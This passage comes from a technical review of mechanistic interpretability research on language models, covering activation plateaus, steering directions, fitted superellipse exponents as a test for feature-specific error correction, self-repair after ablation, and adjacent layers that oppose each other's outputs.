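The model's text barely changes if R is too small and becomes gibberish if R is too large. In most of the examples, an intermediate value produced fluent text that differed meaningfully from the model's usual answer. Random vectors of the same length typically led only to rephrasings, if they changed anything. Mack and Turner infer from this that a direction with an unusually large effect for its length must be structurally important, because later computations evidently use it.

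MELBO directions can't serve as evidence that networks are more sensitive to features than to other directions, because the method selects them for their sensitivity. They would have larger effects than random directions in any network that responds more strongly to some directions than to others, including a purely linear one. Selecting for sensitivity doesn't guarantee that the directions are meaningful, so the finding that they often produce coherent behaviour supports the converse claim, that sensitive directions tend to be meaningful.

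The effect of a MELBO direction doesn't identify a single feature either. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* starts from one MELBO vector and finds more than 800 others, all perpendicular to one another, that make a model behave in much the same way. If the behaviour depended on one read-off direction, the root-mean-square overlap of 800 perpendicular vectors with that direction would be at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. Each vector would typically have to be about 28 times as long as one along the direction itself to have the same linear effect. Either many directions can produce the behaviour, or the vectors are long enough for small overlaps to suffice.

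Much of MELBO's success may not depend on thresholds. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026) compares it with Power Steering, a method that needs less compute and uses the directions that the Jacobian between two layers amplifies most. The Jacobian describes only the linear response to tiny pushes, but Power Steering's results were close to MELBO's on the scores of possible next tokens, and MELBO had only a modest advantage on longer generated text.

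### Contrastive directions

Daniel Lee wanted a "positive" baseline, a direction that experimenters could be confident is a true feature. One way to get such a direction is to train it into the model. Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, fine-tuned a language model so that 16 of the 3,072 dimensions of its residual stream served as flags for the concepts it needed for the text it was writing. The model learned to rely on these flags. They would be useful for checking whether a disturbance experiment can detect a known feature. They are less suitable for testing correction in superposition, because each flag has its own reserved dimension and should suffer little interference from the others.

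Contrastive directions require no retraining. The experimenter writes two sets of prompts that match in everything except one concept and subtracts the mean activation of one set from that of the other:

d = mean(second set) − mean(first set).

Whatever varies from sentence to sentence tends to cancel in the averages, and the shared difference remains.

In March 2026, researchers published a comparison of contrastive directions with SAE latents and random-difference directions. They used three contrasts, each between two sets of 30 prompts: English and Mandarin text, Python and Haskell code, and male and female subjects. They then took ten new prompts from the first set and rotated their activations along the contrastive direction towards the second, for example from English towards Mandarin. They tested Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. They rotated the activations at the last token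 position, at layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and layer 7 in Qwen, and measured the change at the second-to-last layer.

Contrastive directions ended the plateau at much smaller angles than random-difference directions did. The published curves cover all three contrasts for Gemma but only the language contrast for the other two models. For Gemma with the language contrast, the result was the same when the researchers added vectors of increasing length instead of rotating, when they used KL divergence or cosine distance as the measure, and when they disturbed layer 8 instead of layer 2.

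Rotating the activation toward the language direction also changed what the model wrote. In Qwen, the share of Mandarin tokens in the output peaked at about 80 percent at a rotation of around 20 degrees, close to where the response curve peaked. At that angle the original activation keeps 94 percent of its strength, so its weakening can't be the main cause of the increase in Mandarin.

SAE latents mostly behaved like random-difference directions. The researchers pushed along ten of the latents most active on each prompt. Latents chosen at random and latents that respond to the opposite class, such as those active on Mandarin text, gave similar results. The researchers regard this as evidence that SAEs don't find the features the model computes with.

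The tests with latents of the opposite class are the most informative, because strengthening an active latent closely resembles Lindsey's doubling, and a correcting network ought to suppress it. But a latent could also fail this test because it captures only part of a concept. Suppose the contrastive direction for Mandarin is an even sum of 16 perpendicular latents. Each latent then has an overlap of 1/√16 = 0.25 with that direction, so if the later layers respond only to that direction, a push along one latent has to be four times as long to have the same effect. The latents might be real components of how the model represents Mandarin and still look like random directions in this experiment. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later fitted an exponent to answer the separate question of how the latents behave in mixtures.

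The contrastive directions have some of the same problems as the directions Heimersheim and Mendel used. For an English prompt, the direction towards Mandarin subtracts the average English activation and so removes whatever marks the prompt as English. It also leads towards activations that real Mandarin text produces. A random-difference direction does neither. Rotation doesn't solve this, because it removes only the part of the direction parallel to the whole activation, and the marker for English is one component of that activation.

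The removal probably isn't the main cause. In Daniel Lee's closest test to the March 2026 set-up, the push came after GPT-2 small's second layer, and subtracting x made little difference to the late-layer distance. The destination could matter more, since a network that returns disturbed activations to familiar ones would also let through a push towards Mandarin and suppress a push towards nothing in particular. Pushing English prompts along the Python–Haskell direction would test both explanations, because English prose contains no Python to remove and has no obvious Haskell version to reach.

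Three broad contrasts are also a small sample. A text's natural language or programming language affects almost every token that follows, and the researchers chose the contrasts because they expected the model to represent them. At an early layer, the last position still represents mainly the token itself, so the English–Mandarin direction may partly separate English tokens from Mandarin tokens. It is unknown whether a narrow concept that matters only occasionally would end the plateau as early.

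### Early responses and linear read-off

The March 2026 result excludes some explanations, because the response varies by direction in a way related to concepts, which generic nonlinearity alone would not predict. Random-difference directions are also a demanding control, because they have the covariance of real activations. But real activations may still vary more than average along the contrastive directions, which one could check by measuring the variance along each.

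Even if the candidate directions pass that check, the early response fits Chan's suggestion that later layers read information along particular directions. If those layers respond in proportion to a reading along one direction, the response to a push that overlaps with that direction by 0.5 crosses any fixed threshold at a fifth of the length needed by a push with an overlap of 0.1, even though neither response has a plateau.

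When the response has a plateau, the length at which the plateau ends is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the response stays at zero until the reading has changed by 2. The plateau then ends at a length of 4 for the direction with an overlap of 0.5, and at a length of 20 for the one with 0.1. These lengths would be the same whether the layers removed every deviation below 2 from the stream or a neuron with a threshold of 2 did not respond to such deviations and left them there.

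## Single directions against their mixtures

A push can end a plateau early because the later layers read its direction strongly, whether or not they correct anything. To cancel out the strength of this reading, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compare single directions with mixtures. They measure how far an activation can turn towards each of two candidate feature directions before the plateau ends, then turn it towards mixtures of the two. If each feature has a separate threshold, the activation has to turn further towards a mixture than towards a single direction to end the plateau. With proportional read-off, the distance should be the same for both.

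### From response curves to an exponent

In the standard version of the experiment, the researchers run Gemma-2-9B on five-token pieces of web text. They rotate the last position's activation at layer 2, keeping its length constant. They then measure how far the activation at layer 40, the second-to-last layer, moves from its undisturbed value. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the median of this distance over a fixed set of texts passes a threshold.

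They first used one threshold for all directions, but some directions never reached it and others crossed it after a tiny rotation. They then gave each pair of directions its own threshold, a fixed fraction of the largest response along the less responsive direction of the pair, which guarantees that both cross it.

Before mixing two directions, the researchers remove the part of each that is parallel to the activation, and then the overlap between the two. This leaves two perpendicular vectors of length 1, u₁ and u₂. A mixing angle φ sets the proportions:

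u(φ) = cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂.

At φ = 45 degrees, u(φ) is an even mixture, with 0.71 of each direction. The researchers rotate the activation towards u(φ) for many values of φ and record the angle α at which the plateau breaks each time.

To summarise these angles in one number, they assume that the response to a disturbance δ has the form

R(δ) = G(Σ wᵢ |fᵢ · δ|^p).

Here the fᵢ are the directions that the network treats specially, each weight wᵢ describes how sensitive it is to one of them, and G converts the sum into a distance. A rotation by α towards u(φ) adds a component of ‖a‖ sin α cos φ along u₁ and one of ‖a‖ sin α sin φ along u₂. It also shortens the original activation, but this change is perpendicular to both directions and drops out of the sum. If other features contribute little, the plateau ends when

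w₁ (‖a‖ sin α cos φ)^p + w₂ (‖a‖ sin α sin φ)^p

reaches a certain value. The single directions, which end the plateau at angles α₁ and α₂, determine the two weights. Substituting them gives

|x|^p + |y|^p = 1, where x = sin α cos φ / sin α₁ and y = sin α sin φ / sin α₂.

This curve is a superellipse, and the researchers choose the p that best fits the measured points, typically 33 of them. Because x and y measure each component in units of the push that is sufficient along that direction alone, it doesn't matter if the network is ten times as sensitive to one direction as to the other.

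Shortening the original activation might still affect the response, since it weakens every feature that was already active. But if that were the only cause, all mixtures would end the plateau at the same angle and p would be 2, so shortening can't explain a higher value.

With p = 2 the curve is a circle, so the plateau extends equally far along mixtures and single directions. As p increases, the curve approaches a square, for which the plateau ends only when one of the two components reaches its own threshold. For an even mixture x and y are equal, so 2x^p = 1, and the plateau extends to a distance of √2 · x = 2^(1/2 − 1/p). This approaches √2 as p increases, so the plateau extends at most about 41 percent further along an even mixture than along a single direction, even if the thresholds are completely independent.

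### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that feature-specific error correction in superposition requires p > 2. With p = 2, the response depends only on the quadratic form δᵀAδ, where A = Σ wᵢ fᵢ fᵢᵀ. A set of perpendicular axes and a sensitivity for each describe this form completely, and there are no more axes than dimensions. It therefore can't single out 20,000 feature directions in a 768-dimensional space.

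For example, suppose three features lie in a plane, with neighbouring directions 60 degrees apart and all weights equal to 1. A push of length 1 along one feature gives a sum of 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. A push of the same length halfway between two neighbouring features gives 0.75 + 0.75 + 0 = 1.5. The response is the same in every direction, even though the weights are assigned to only three.

The researchers add that p = 2 fails even without superposition. If two perpendicular features have weights of 4 and 1, an even mixture scores 2.5, so the network responds more to the mixture than to the weaker feature. If the weights are equal, the network responds equally to both features and all their mixtures.

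An exponent above 2 makes it possible to favour more directions than there are dimensions, but doesn't guarantee it. With p = 3, the three features in the plane give 1.25 along a feature and 1.30 halfway between two, so the mixture is the more effective push. In this very crowded example, a push along a feature is more effective only when p exceeds 4. Unequal weights can also make a mixture more effective than the weaker feature at any finite exponent.

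In a large space the features overlap less, but there are many more of them. When we apply the researchers' response model to 20,000 random feature directions with equal weights in 768 dimensions, the numbers used earlier for GPT-2 small, a random push must be about 2 percent longer than a push along a feature for p = 2, 5 percent for p = 2.4, 19 percent for p = 3 and 81 percent for p = 4. A value of p slightly above 2 would thus give such a network very little feature-specific correction.

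### The measured exponents

The experiment uses 33 contrastive directions: 14 for concepts such as gender, tense, honesty and wealth, ten for natural languages and nine for programming languages. These form 528 pairs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discarded the 210 pairs with an overlap of 0.1 or more, because making such directions perpendicular would change them too much.

The researchers also tested SAE latents, MELBO directions and three kinds of control. One control uses PCA (principal component analysis), which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. The last column of the table converts the mean exponent into the extra distance an even mixture has to go.

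| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The effect is small in absolute terms. If the plateau ends at 20 degrees along each of two contrastive directions, an exponent of 2.42 means it ends at 21.3 degrees along their even mixture. The effect is still fairly clear statistically for contrastive directions and SAE latents, but the interval for MELBO directions only just excludes 2. The pairs are not independent, because each direction appears in many of them, so the researchers resampled directions instead of pairs.

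Larger mixtures should make the effect easier to see. In the same response model, an even mixture of n perpendicular features has to go n^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as a single feature to produce the same response. At p = 2.42, that is 22 percent further for ten features and 49 percent further for a hundred. *Finding features in transformers*, the March 2026 comparison of contrastive directions with SAE latents, had already raised the question of how the response changes with the number of disturbed features.

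The exponents also show that the early response to contrastive directions must have another cause. At an exponent of 2.42, a feature direction had only a 5 percent advantage over a random one in the calculation with 20,000 equally weighted features. Gemma has different dimensions and an unknown number of features, but contrastive directions ended its plateau at much smaller angles than random-difference directions did. The later layers probably just give contrastive directions larger weights, the kind of difference the test removes.

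Two of the controls were almost certain to give an exponent near 2, so we learn less from them than it seems. A mixture of two random directions is itself a random direction, so on average it ends the plateau at the same distance as the original two, whatever the network is like. Much the same is true of the random-difference directions. In this study, each is an average of differences between randomly paired activations, and the more pairs are averaged, the more a mixture of two such directions resembles another of the same kind. Both controls still confirm that the fitting procedure doesn't produce high exponents by itself.

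The PCA control is more informative because a mixture of two principal components is not a principal component. Its exponent is 2.03, so high variance along a direction isn't enough to raise p. This removes one of the main worries about contrastive directions, that real activations may vary unusually much along them.

The researchers also checked that a mixture of two directions combines their effects on the text. They had Gemma continue "The other day I met someone who". After a rotation towards poverty, Gemma wrote about a man who had no money for food, and after one towards female subjects, it wrote about a girl's earrings. After a rotation towards a mixture of the two, it wrote about a homeless woman who slept on the street. The researchers caution that such results do not show that a direction is one of the model's features.

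Another experiment gradually turned each direction in 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards a random one. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. So the exponent p depends on how close a direction is to the contrastive one, and a direction needn't match exactly to have a raised exponent. But the experiment turned the directions only towards random ones. Other directions near the contrastive ones may have a higher exponent, as we would expect if contrastive directions only approximate the true features.

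The mean exponent for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 in all the variations tested. These were adding vectors instead of rotating, disturbing layers 5, 10 and 20, measuring at layers 30 and 35, changing the token position, halving and doubling the threshold, and using texts from English and Chinese Wikipedia and a collection of computer code. The results were similar in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. Equal mixtures had to go between 4 and 9 percent further than single directions.

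The exponent also stayed above 2 with cosine distance or KL divergence as the measure. KL divergence starts flat, which can make a plateau look flatter than it is, but this should matter little here because the test depends only on where the response crosses a threshold, not on the curve's shape before that.

This is good evidence that the result for contrastive directions holds for more than one model and more than one measure. But the published variations cover only contrastive directions, so we don't know whether the result for SAE latents, which comes only from Gemma, holds in other models.

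### Exponents for features that are known

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim validated their method on a version of Vaintrob's denoiser, whose features are known. They used networks with 1,024 neurons and 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features. They kept two features present and pushed along pairs of absent ones. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and highest for the network with 16,384 features.

In the network with 8,192 features, pushes along either of two single features ended the plateau at lengths between 4.1 and 4.3. A push along an even mixture of the two ended it at 4.70, and a typical random push at 5.93. When the researchers turned the directions away from the true features, the exponent fell towards 2, as it had in Gemma. At an overlap of about 0.8, it was between 2.3 and 2.6.

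They infer that their exponents for language models are probably too low. If contrastive directions overlap with the true features by only 0.8, an observed exponent of 2.3 could correspond to a true exponent of 3 or more. By the earlier calculation, at an exponent between 3 and 3.4 a random push has to be 19 to 38 percent longer than a push along a feature, so the correction would be larger. But nobody knows the overlap in a language model, and perfectly aligned directions with a true exponent of 2.3 would also produce an observed 2.3. The researchers place little weight on the specific values from the denoiser because it differs so much from a language model.

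We would expect a high exponent in this network because its neurons apply tanh(x)³, which grows with the cube of a small input. If two features had separate neurons and the outputs were perpendicular, the squared response to a small push would be proportional to x⁶ + y⁶, which corresponds to p = 6. The measured exponent is 3 to 3.4, probably because the features share neurons and tanh levels off at larger inputs.

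The plateau also ends far outside the range in which the denoiser has to work. A present feature has the value 1, and the noise typically has a size of about 0.17. At a length of 4.1, an absent feature has been pushed to about four times the value it has when present. The plateau extends this far because the researchers set the threshold at half the largest response to pushes of up to 25. The measured exponent describes how the network responds to these extreme values, and only indirectly how it removes an error of 0.2.

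### High exponents without correction

The denoiser shows that the test can give a high exponent for a network that corrects errors. We also need to know whether it gives 2 for a network that has thresholds but corrects nothing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not test such a network. The calculation below, which is not theirs, shows that its exponent can also be high.

Suppose two neurons read perpendicular directions. Each outputs the amount by which its reading exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't. They write to perpendicular directions at a later layer, so the size of the total response is the Euclidean length of the two outputs. We say the plateau ends when that length reaches 1.

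A push along one direction breaks the plateau at a length of 2. An even mixture of length L gives each neuron a reading of L/√2, so the response is

√2 · (L/√2 − 1) = L − 1.41,

and it reaches 1 when L = 2.41. The mixture has to go 21 percent further than a single direction, which corresponds to an exponent of about 4.4. This is higher than any average that the researchers report, for language models or for the denoiser. Yet no neuron has moved a disturbed value back towards its valid value. The whole push is still in the residual stream, where a later neuron could respond to it.

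The exponent p can exceed 2 without a threshold. If each neuron's output grows in proportion to its reading raised to the power k, p is 2k. A p of 2.42 therefore requires only k = 1.21, which is slightly faster than proportional growth. The MLPs in GPT-2 Large were less sensitive on the plateau than at its edge, so we would expect p to be above 2 for any two directions that such MLPs read separately.

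The exponent in the two-neuron example also depends on the response threshold at which we count the plateau as broken. With a threshold of 5 instead of 1, the exponent is 2.5. Halving that threshold raises the exponent to 2.95, and doubling it lowers the exponent to 2.24. In Gemma, the mean exponent stayed below 2.63 when the researchers halved the threshold, so two neurons with the same sharp threshold are too simple a model. Many neurons with different thresholds would probably give a steadier exponent, also without correcting any errors.

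An exponent above 2 does count against purely proportional read-off, though with one gap. A proportional response gives exactly 2 only if the two pushes cause perpendicular changes at the measuring layer. Making the directions perpendicular at layer 2 doesn't ensure that their effects are still perpendicular at layer 40. If the effects are at an angle θ, the boundary is

x² + y² + 2xy · cos θ = 1,

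which is a tilted ellipse. An even mixture then has a length of 1/√(1 + cos θ). At an angle of just over 96 degrees, the two effects cancel a little and the mixture has to go 6 percent further, as with an exponent of 2.42. The ellipse differs from the fitted superellipse by only about 1 percent of its radius. The superellipses fit the measurements to within 2 percent in a typical case, and this isn't precise enough to exclude the ellipse.

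For unrelated pairs, angles above and below 90 degrees should occur about equally often, which would leave the median exponent near 2. A median of 2.30 would require the effects of contrastive directions to oppose each other systematically. There is no obvious reason why they should. One could test this by reversing one of the two directions, for example by turning towards wealth instead of poverty. With proportional read-off, the angle of 96 degrees would become 84, and the mixture would end the plateau about 5 percent earlier than a single direction. With a separate threshold for each pole, the mixture would have to go further than a single direction both before and after the reversal.

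The network in *Compressed computation under L4 loss is likely computation in superposition* would also be a useful control. Its features are known, and it computes in superposition without correcting errors. Because its neurons have no biases, doubling an input doubles the output when no other feature is active, so there is no plateau. For two features whose codewords hardly overlap, the exponent should be close to 2. That result would show that computation in superposition can occur without a raised exponent. Its developers plan to use the network to test other interpretability methods.

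### Why SAE latents can look ordinary and still have high exponents

In the March 2026 experiment, SAE latents mostly looked like random-difference directions. The exponent of 2.28 for SAE latents does not contradict this. The two experiments measure different things, because the exponent is calculated after dividing each component by the distance at which that direction alone ends the plateau.

If latents and random-difference directions all ended the plateau at 40 degrees, they would look the same in the March experiment. But an even mixture of two latents with an exponent of 2.28 would end it at 42 degrees, while a mixture of two random-difference directions would end it at slightly over 40. A latent can therefore have ordinary sensitivity and still have more effect than its mixtures with other latents.

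The two-neuron example shows how this could happen. If each latent overlaps by only 0.25 with the direction its neuron reads, all pushes have to be four times as long, so a single latent ends the plateau at a length of 8 and an even mixture at 9.66. The latents are much less effective, but the ratio of the two lengths is still 1.21 and the exponent is still 4.4.

The exponent also helps test whether latents appear ordinary because each captures only part of a broad concept, which the later layers read as a whole. The March experiment left this question open. If so, two latents from the same concept would add up in a single reading, and their even mixture would need only 0.71 times the length of either alone. This corresponds to an exponent of 1. The average was 2.28, so the latents in most pairs are probably not fragments of the same concept, though they could still be fragments of different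 ones.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured exponents for only 33 of the autoencoder's roughly 16,000 latents, the ones most active on a sample of 10,000 short texts. Very active latents may represent common properties of text that many later neurons use, so a typical latent could have a different exponent.

### Mixtures that are less familiar

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their main result would hold even if plateaus had nothing to do with error correction, because contrastive directions would still differ from the controls in how they compare with their mixtures. That is correct, but the result would then be about the network's sensitivity, and we could no longer conclude that the network corrects interference.

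The proposed alternative explanation, that the network generally moves activations back towards familiar ones, could also account for a higher exponent, because a mixture of two directions may be less familiar than either direction alone. For example, changing English prose into Haskell code or into Arabic gives a kind of text with many real examples, but a mixture of Haskell and Arabic is rare. If this explanation is right, pairs of concepts that often occur together, such as past tense and female subjects, should have lower exponents than pairs that rarely do.

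Differences between individual activations would make a useful control for this explanation. For example, an experimenter could turn one prompt's activation towards the activations of two unrelated texts, and then towards a mixture of the two. Each single direction leads to a real activation but involves many features. If such pairs also had exponents above 2, the cause would more likely be familiarity than separate thresholds for individual features. Averaging over many random pairs, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did for their random-difference directions, removes this similarity to particular texts.

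### High exponents as a way to find features

If features have high exponents, one could look for unknown features by searching for directions that maximise p, using ordinary text rather than labelled examples of a concept. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this in preliminary experiments that they have not published in detail. They found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features, and concluded that p > 2 seems to be necessary for a direction to be a feature, but not sufficient.

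The two-neuron example suggests one reason: a neuron with a threshold can respond to a direction that has no clear meaning. Weaknesses in the measure can also affect the search's results. For example, the search might return two directions whose later effects partly cancel, which raises the fitted exponent even if the response is proportional. The researchers propose running the search on the denoiser, where they could check directly whether the resulting directions are true features.

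A later result makes it less certain that p > 2 is necessary. *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* describes applying the test to directions from J-lens, an Anthropic method that assigns a direction to each token. The experiment, which Neel Nanda suggested, disturbed layer 36 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B. The directions for English words overlapped so much that only one pair met the limit of 0.1, so the researchers raised the limit to 0.25 for English. For Chinese they could keep a strict limit, and they tested 100 pairs without repeating a word.

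The J-lens directions had no more effect than their mixtures, although contrastive directions again had exponents above 2. This made the researchers less confident in both J-lens and their exponent test, because J-lens had seemed to work well in other respects and they had measured the exponent successfully in other models. If J-lens directions are features that the model computes with, then a direction can be a feature without having an exponent above 2.

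## Layers and heads that offset one another

The J-lens result casts doubt on the exponent test, so evidence from other methods matters more. Researchers have several times seen one part of a language model offset a change in another part, and have called this repair, correction or resistance. How much this resembles the correction of interference depends on what counts as the error, what detects it and whether the response is specific to a feature.

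### Self-repair after ablation

Researchers often study what a component does by ablating it, that is, replacing its output with something uninformative, such as its output on an unrelated prompt. Wang and colleagues ablated attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy a name to the end of a sentence, and other heads copied the name instead. The researchers suspected that this resulted from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns to work without them.

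In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) saw the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and recorded the logit of the model's top next token, which is its score before softmax converts scores into probabilities. A layer's direct effect is the amount its output adds to this logit. Ablating a layer should lower the logit by at least that much, because later layers also lose one of their inputs, but the drop was usually smaller. For layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70 percent of the lost direct effect.

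This figure combines two effects that McGrath and colleagues distinguish, erasure and backup. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example of erasure in which one component raises a logit by x and a later component responds by lowering it by 0.7x, for a net gain of 0.3x. Ablating the first component also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. By the usual measure the network has repaired 70 percent of the damage, but nothing has replaced the missing output. The later component shrinks signal and error by the same proportion, so the relative error doesn't change. A backup is inactive until the original is missing, and then supplies the value itself.

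Much of the compensation in Chinchilla was of the erasing kind. Compensation was most predictable after ablating layer 23 of 32, whose direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in compensation. Almost all of that compensation came from MLPs that had been lowering the top token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. After ablations in earlier layers, more of the compensation came from attention layers that increased their contribution.

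The backup heads in GPT-2 small are closer to real repair, though they may not need to detect an error. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the original heads normally read, the backup heads began to copy names too. Both groups apparently respond to a signal that a name is needed, and the original heads seem to remove that signal once they have copied the name. If the original heads are missing, the signal remains and the backup heads respond to it.

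This response is specific to a task, but it differs from the rounding that theories of superposition predict. A layer that rounds would leave an ablated feature at 0, because 0 is a valid value, whereas restoring the feature requires a second source of the same information. McGrath and colleagues measured effects on logits and did not determine whether the network also repairs features that later layers use.

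### What LayerNorm contributes

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads in several model families on ordinary training text, including a million tokens for the Pythia models. They found self-repair even for heads in Pythia's last layer. The attention and MLP parts of a Pythia layer run in parallel, so neither can compensate for ablating a head in that layer, and only the final LayerNorm comes afterwards.

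LayerNorm divides the stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. A head with a large direct effect usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating it shortens the stream and reduces the factor to S′. The logit of the correct token then changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE,

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the head adds 0.5 to a logit of 10, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so rescaling has made up for 38 percent of the loss.

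Rescaling does much less to restore the prediction, which depends on differences between logits. If a rival token has a logit of 8, the correct token's lead was 2 before the ablation. After the ablation, the lead is 1.53 with rescaling and would be 1.5 without it. LayerNorm rescales all content alike, without any error detection, so this part of self-repair is a passive effect of its nonlinearity.

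Across many layers and models, LayerNorm made up for an average of about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect was largest. Rushing and Nanda treat this number as rough. The raw percentages included extreme values, so they capped each one between 0 and 100. An average of 30 could therefore also mean that LayerNorm offsets the entire effect on 30 percent of these tokens and none of it on the others. The 30 percent is also a share of the head's direct effect, not of the total self-repair, so we can't conclude that attention and the MLPs account for the other 70 percent. We also can't add it to McGrath and colleagues' 70 percent, which was measured on whole layers in another model.

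The active part of self-repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the loss. A few MLP neurons often accounted for much of it. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10 percent of one head's effect in over 40 percent of cases. These were mostly erasing neurons whose response weakened, and different neurons were involved on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16 percent of the tokens.

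Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repaired themselves purposefully. After finding the LayerNorm effect, they warned that other cases might also be side effects of activations that no text produces. Heimersheim gave a similar warning about the plateau results.

### Adjacent layers that write opposing vectors

A later discovery avoids this problem because it concerns ordinary runs of the model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream at the same token. Patrawala and colleagues first presented the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. If c is a layer's contribution, the measure is the cosine between the contributions of two layers,

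cos(cᵢ, cⱼ) = cᵢ · cⱼ / (‖cᵢ‖ ‖cⱼ‖),

averaged over about 100,000 tokens. It is positive if the layers reinforce each other and negative if one partly reverses the other.

Cosines between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 and were as low as −0.4 for some pairs, while layers further apart had cosines around zero or above. The researchers call this opposition between neighbouring layers the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism (TLCM). They found it in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, but not in GPT-2 or Phi.

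If two contributions have equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the later one removes 20 percent of the earlier one. This removal accounts for only 4 percent of the later vector's squared length, and the other 96 percent is orthogonal to the earlier vector. The reversal is therefore a modest part of what a layer writes, but it is much too large to be chance. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/64, so the researchers' cutoff of −0.1 is more than six standard deviations below zero. When the baseline was instead real outputs from the two layers, paired across unrelated tokens, a typical case was about three standard deviations away from it. A constant vector that one layer always adds and the next always subtracts would also appear in these mismatched pairs, so it can't be the whole explanation.

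Training produces the effect. In OLMo 7B, there was no consistent sign of it after 5 percent of training, but it had appeared in the middle layers by 21 percent and then spread. In Llama 3.1 8B, newlines averaged about 12 pairs of neighbouring layers below the cutoff, while the word "sustainability" had about 8. Numbers, dates and punctuation also had high counts. Counts rose by about one for every thousand tokens of preceding text. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the effect is related to using context.

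Most of the opposition comes from the MLPs. Their outputs had negative cosine similarity with the output of the previous MLP and with that of the attention part just before them, whereas attention outputs tended to reinforce one another. The freezing tests in GPT-2 Large also pointed to the MLPs, so the two results agree at least on that.

The researchers tested whether the later layer reacts to the earlier one by multiplying the earlier layer's contribution by 1 + α before the later layer read the stream. Doubling the contribution (α = 1) made the later layer oppose it more. Removing it (α = −1) turned the cosine positive in some layers, mostly early in the network, where the later layer wrote some of what was missing. Between these extremes, the cosine changed almost in proportion to α.

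### Does the later layer remove an error?

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers "propose and reject", with one layer writing several candidate features and the next using the context to remove the wrong ones. When a model reads "202" at the end of a long number, for example, one layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might keep only the one that fits. The error would then be a wrong candidate feature rather than interference between overlapping features. The researchers did not test this hypothesis.

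Their scaling experiment is evidence against simple rounding. Suppose a layer's contribution sets several features to 1. The three-neuron correction layer would write nothing at α = 0 or α = −1, where the features have valid values. It would oppose small changes from either value and pull doubled features back. Instead, the observed response was nearly proportional to α, and the opposition was already present at α = 0, without any disturbance. A layer that erases a fixed share of what it reads would behave like this. However, the experiment scales the earlier layer's entire output at once, so it could miss rounding in a few features.

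The later layer erases some parts of the earlier contribution more than others. Patrawala and colleagues computed the later layer's Jacobian J and found the eigenvalues of its symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2. For a push along an eigenvector, the eigenvalue is the part of the layer's response that lies along the push. A value of −1 means the layer cancels the push in that direction, 0 means it leaves the push alone, and a positive value means it reinforces the push. They examined the eigenvalues for the fifty directions in which the earlier contribution was strongest, which accounted for a little over 15 percent of its variance, in 50 cases with TLCM and 50 without. The eigenvalues clustered around −1 and +0.5 with TLCM, and around 0 without it.

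Removing directions can reduce relative error if the errors lie mostly in those directions, as in Arora and colleagues' argument about linear layers. But nobody has shown that the errors do lie there. The removed directions might hold intermediate results that the next layer has just used and no longer needs. Patrawala and colleagues find such early removal puzzling, since waiting a few layers would let more of the network use the information.

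An eigenvalue of −1 also doesn't guarantee that a disturbance disappears. For example, suppose a layer only copies, reading a direction r and writing twice the reading along a perpendicular direction w. The symmetric part of its Jacobian has eigenvalues of +1 and −1. The −1 eigenvalue corresponds to the disturbance (r − w)/√2, which the layer turns into (r + w)/√2. Nothing remains along the original direction, but the disturbance is as long as before and the reading along r hasn't changed. This kind of copying can't explain the full pattern in Llama, because it produces equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, and about 3,000 of Llama's 4,096 were negative. Measuring how much of the earlier contribution remains after the later layer would be more direct.

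To test whether the later layer removes wrong guesses or content that has already been used, one could choose a feature that is right in some contexts and wrong in others, such as the feature for millions. If the layer removes wrong guesses, it should remove this feature only when the number is not in the millions, whereas if it clears used content, it should remove the feature whether or not the number is in the millions.

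TLCM is not necessary for activation plateaus. Most of the early plateau experiments used GPT-2, which lacks TLCM, and Janiak and colleagues saw similar stable regions in Phi.

### Returning to the topic during steering

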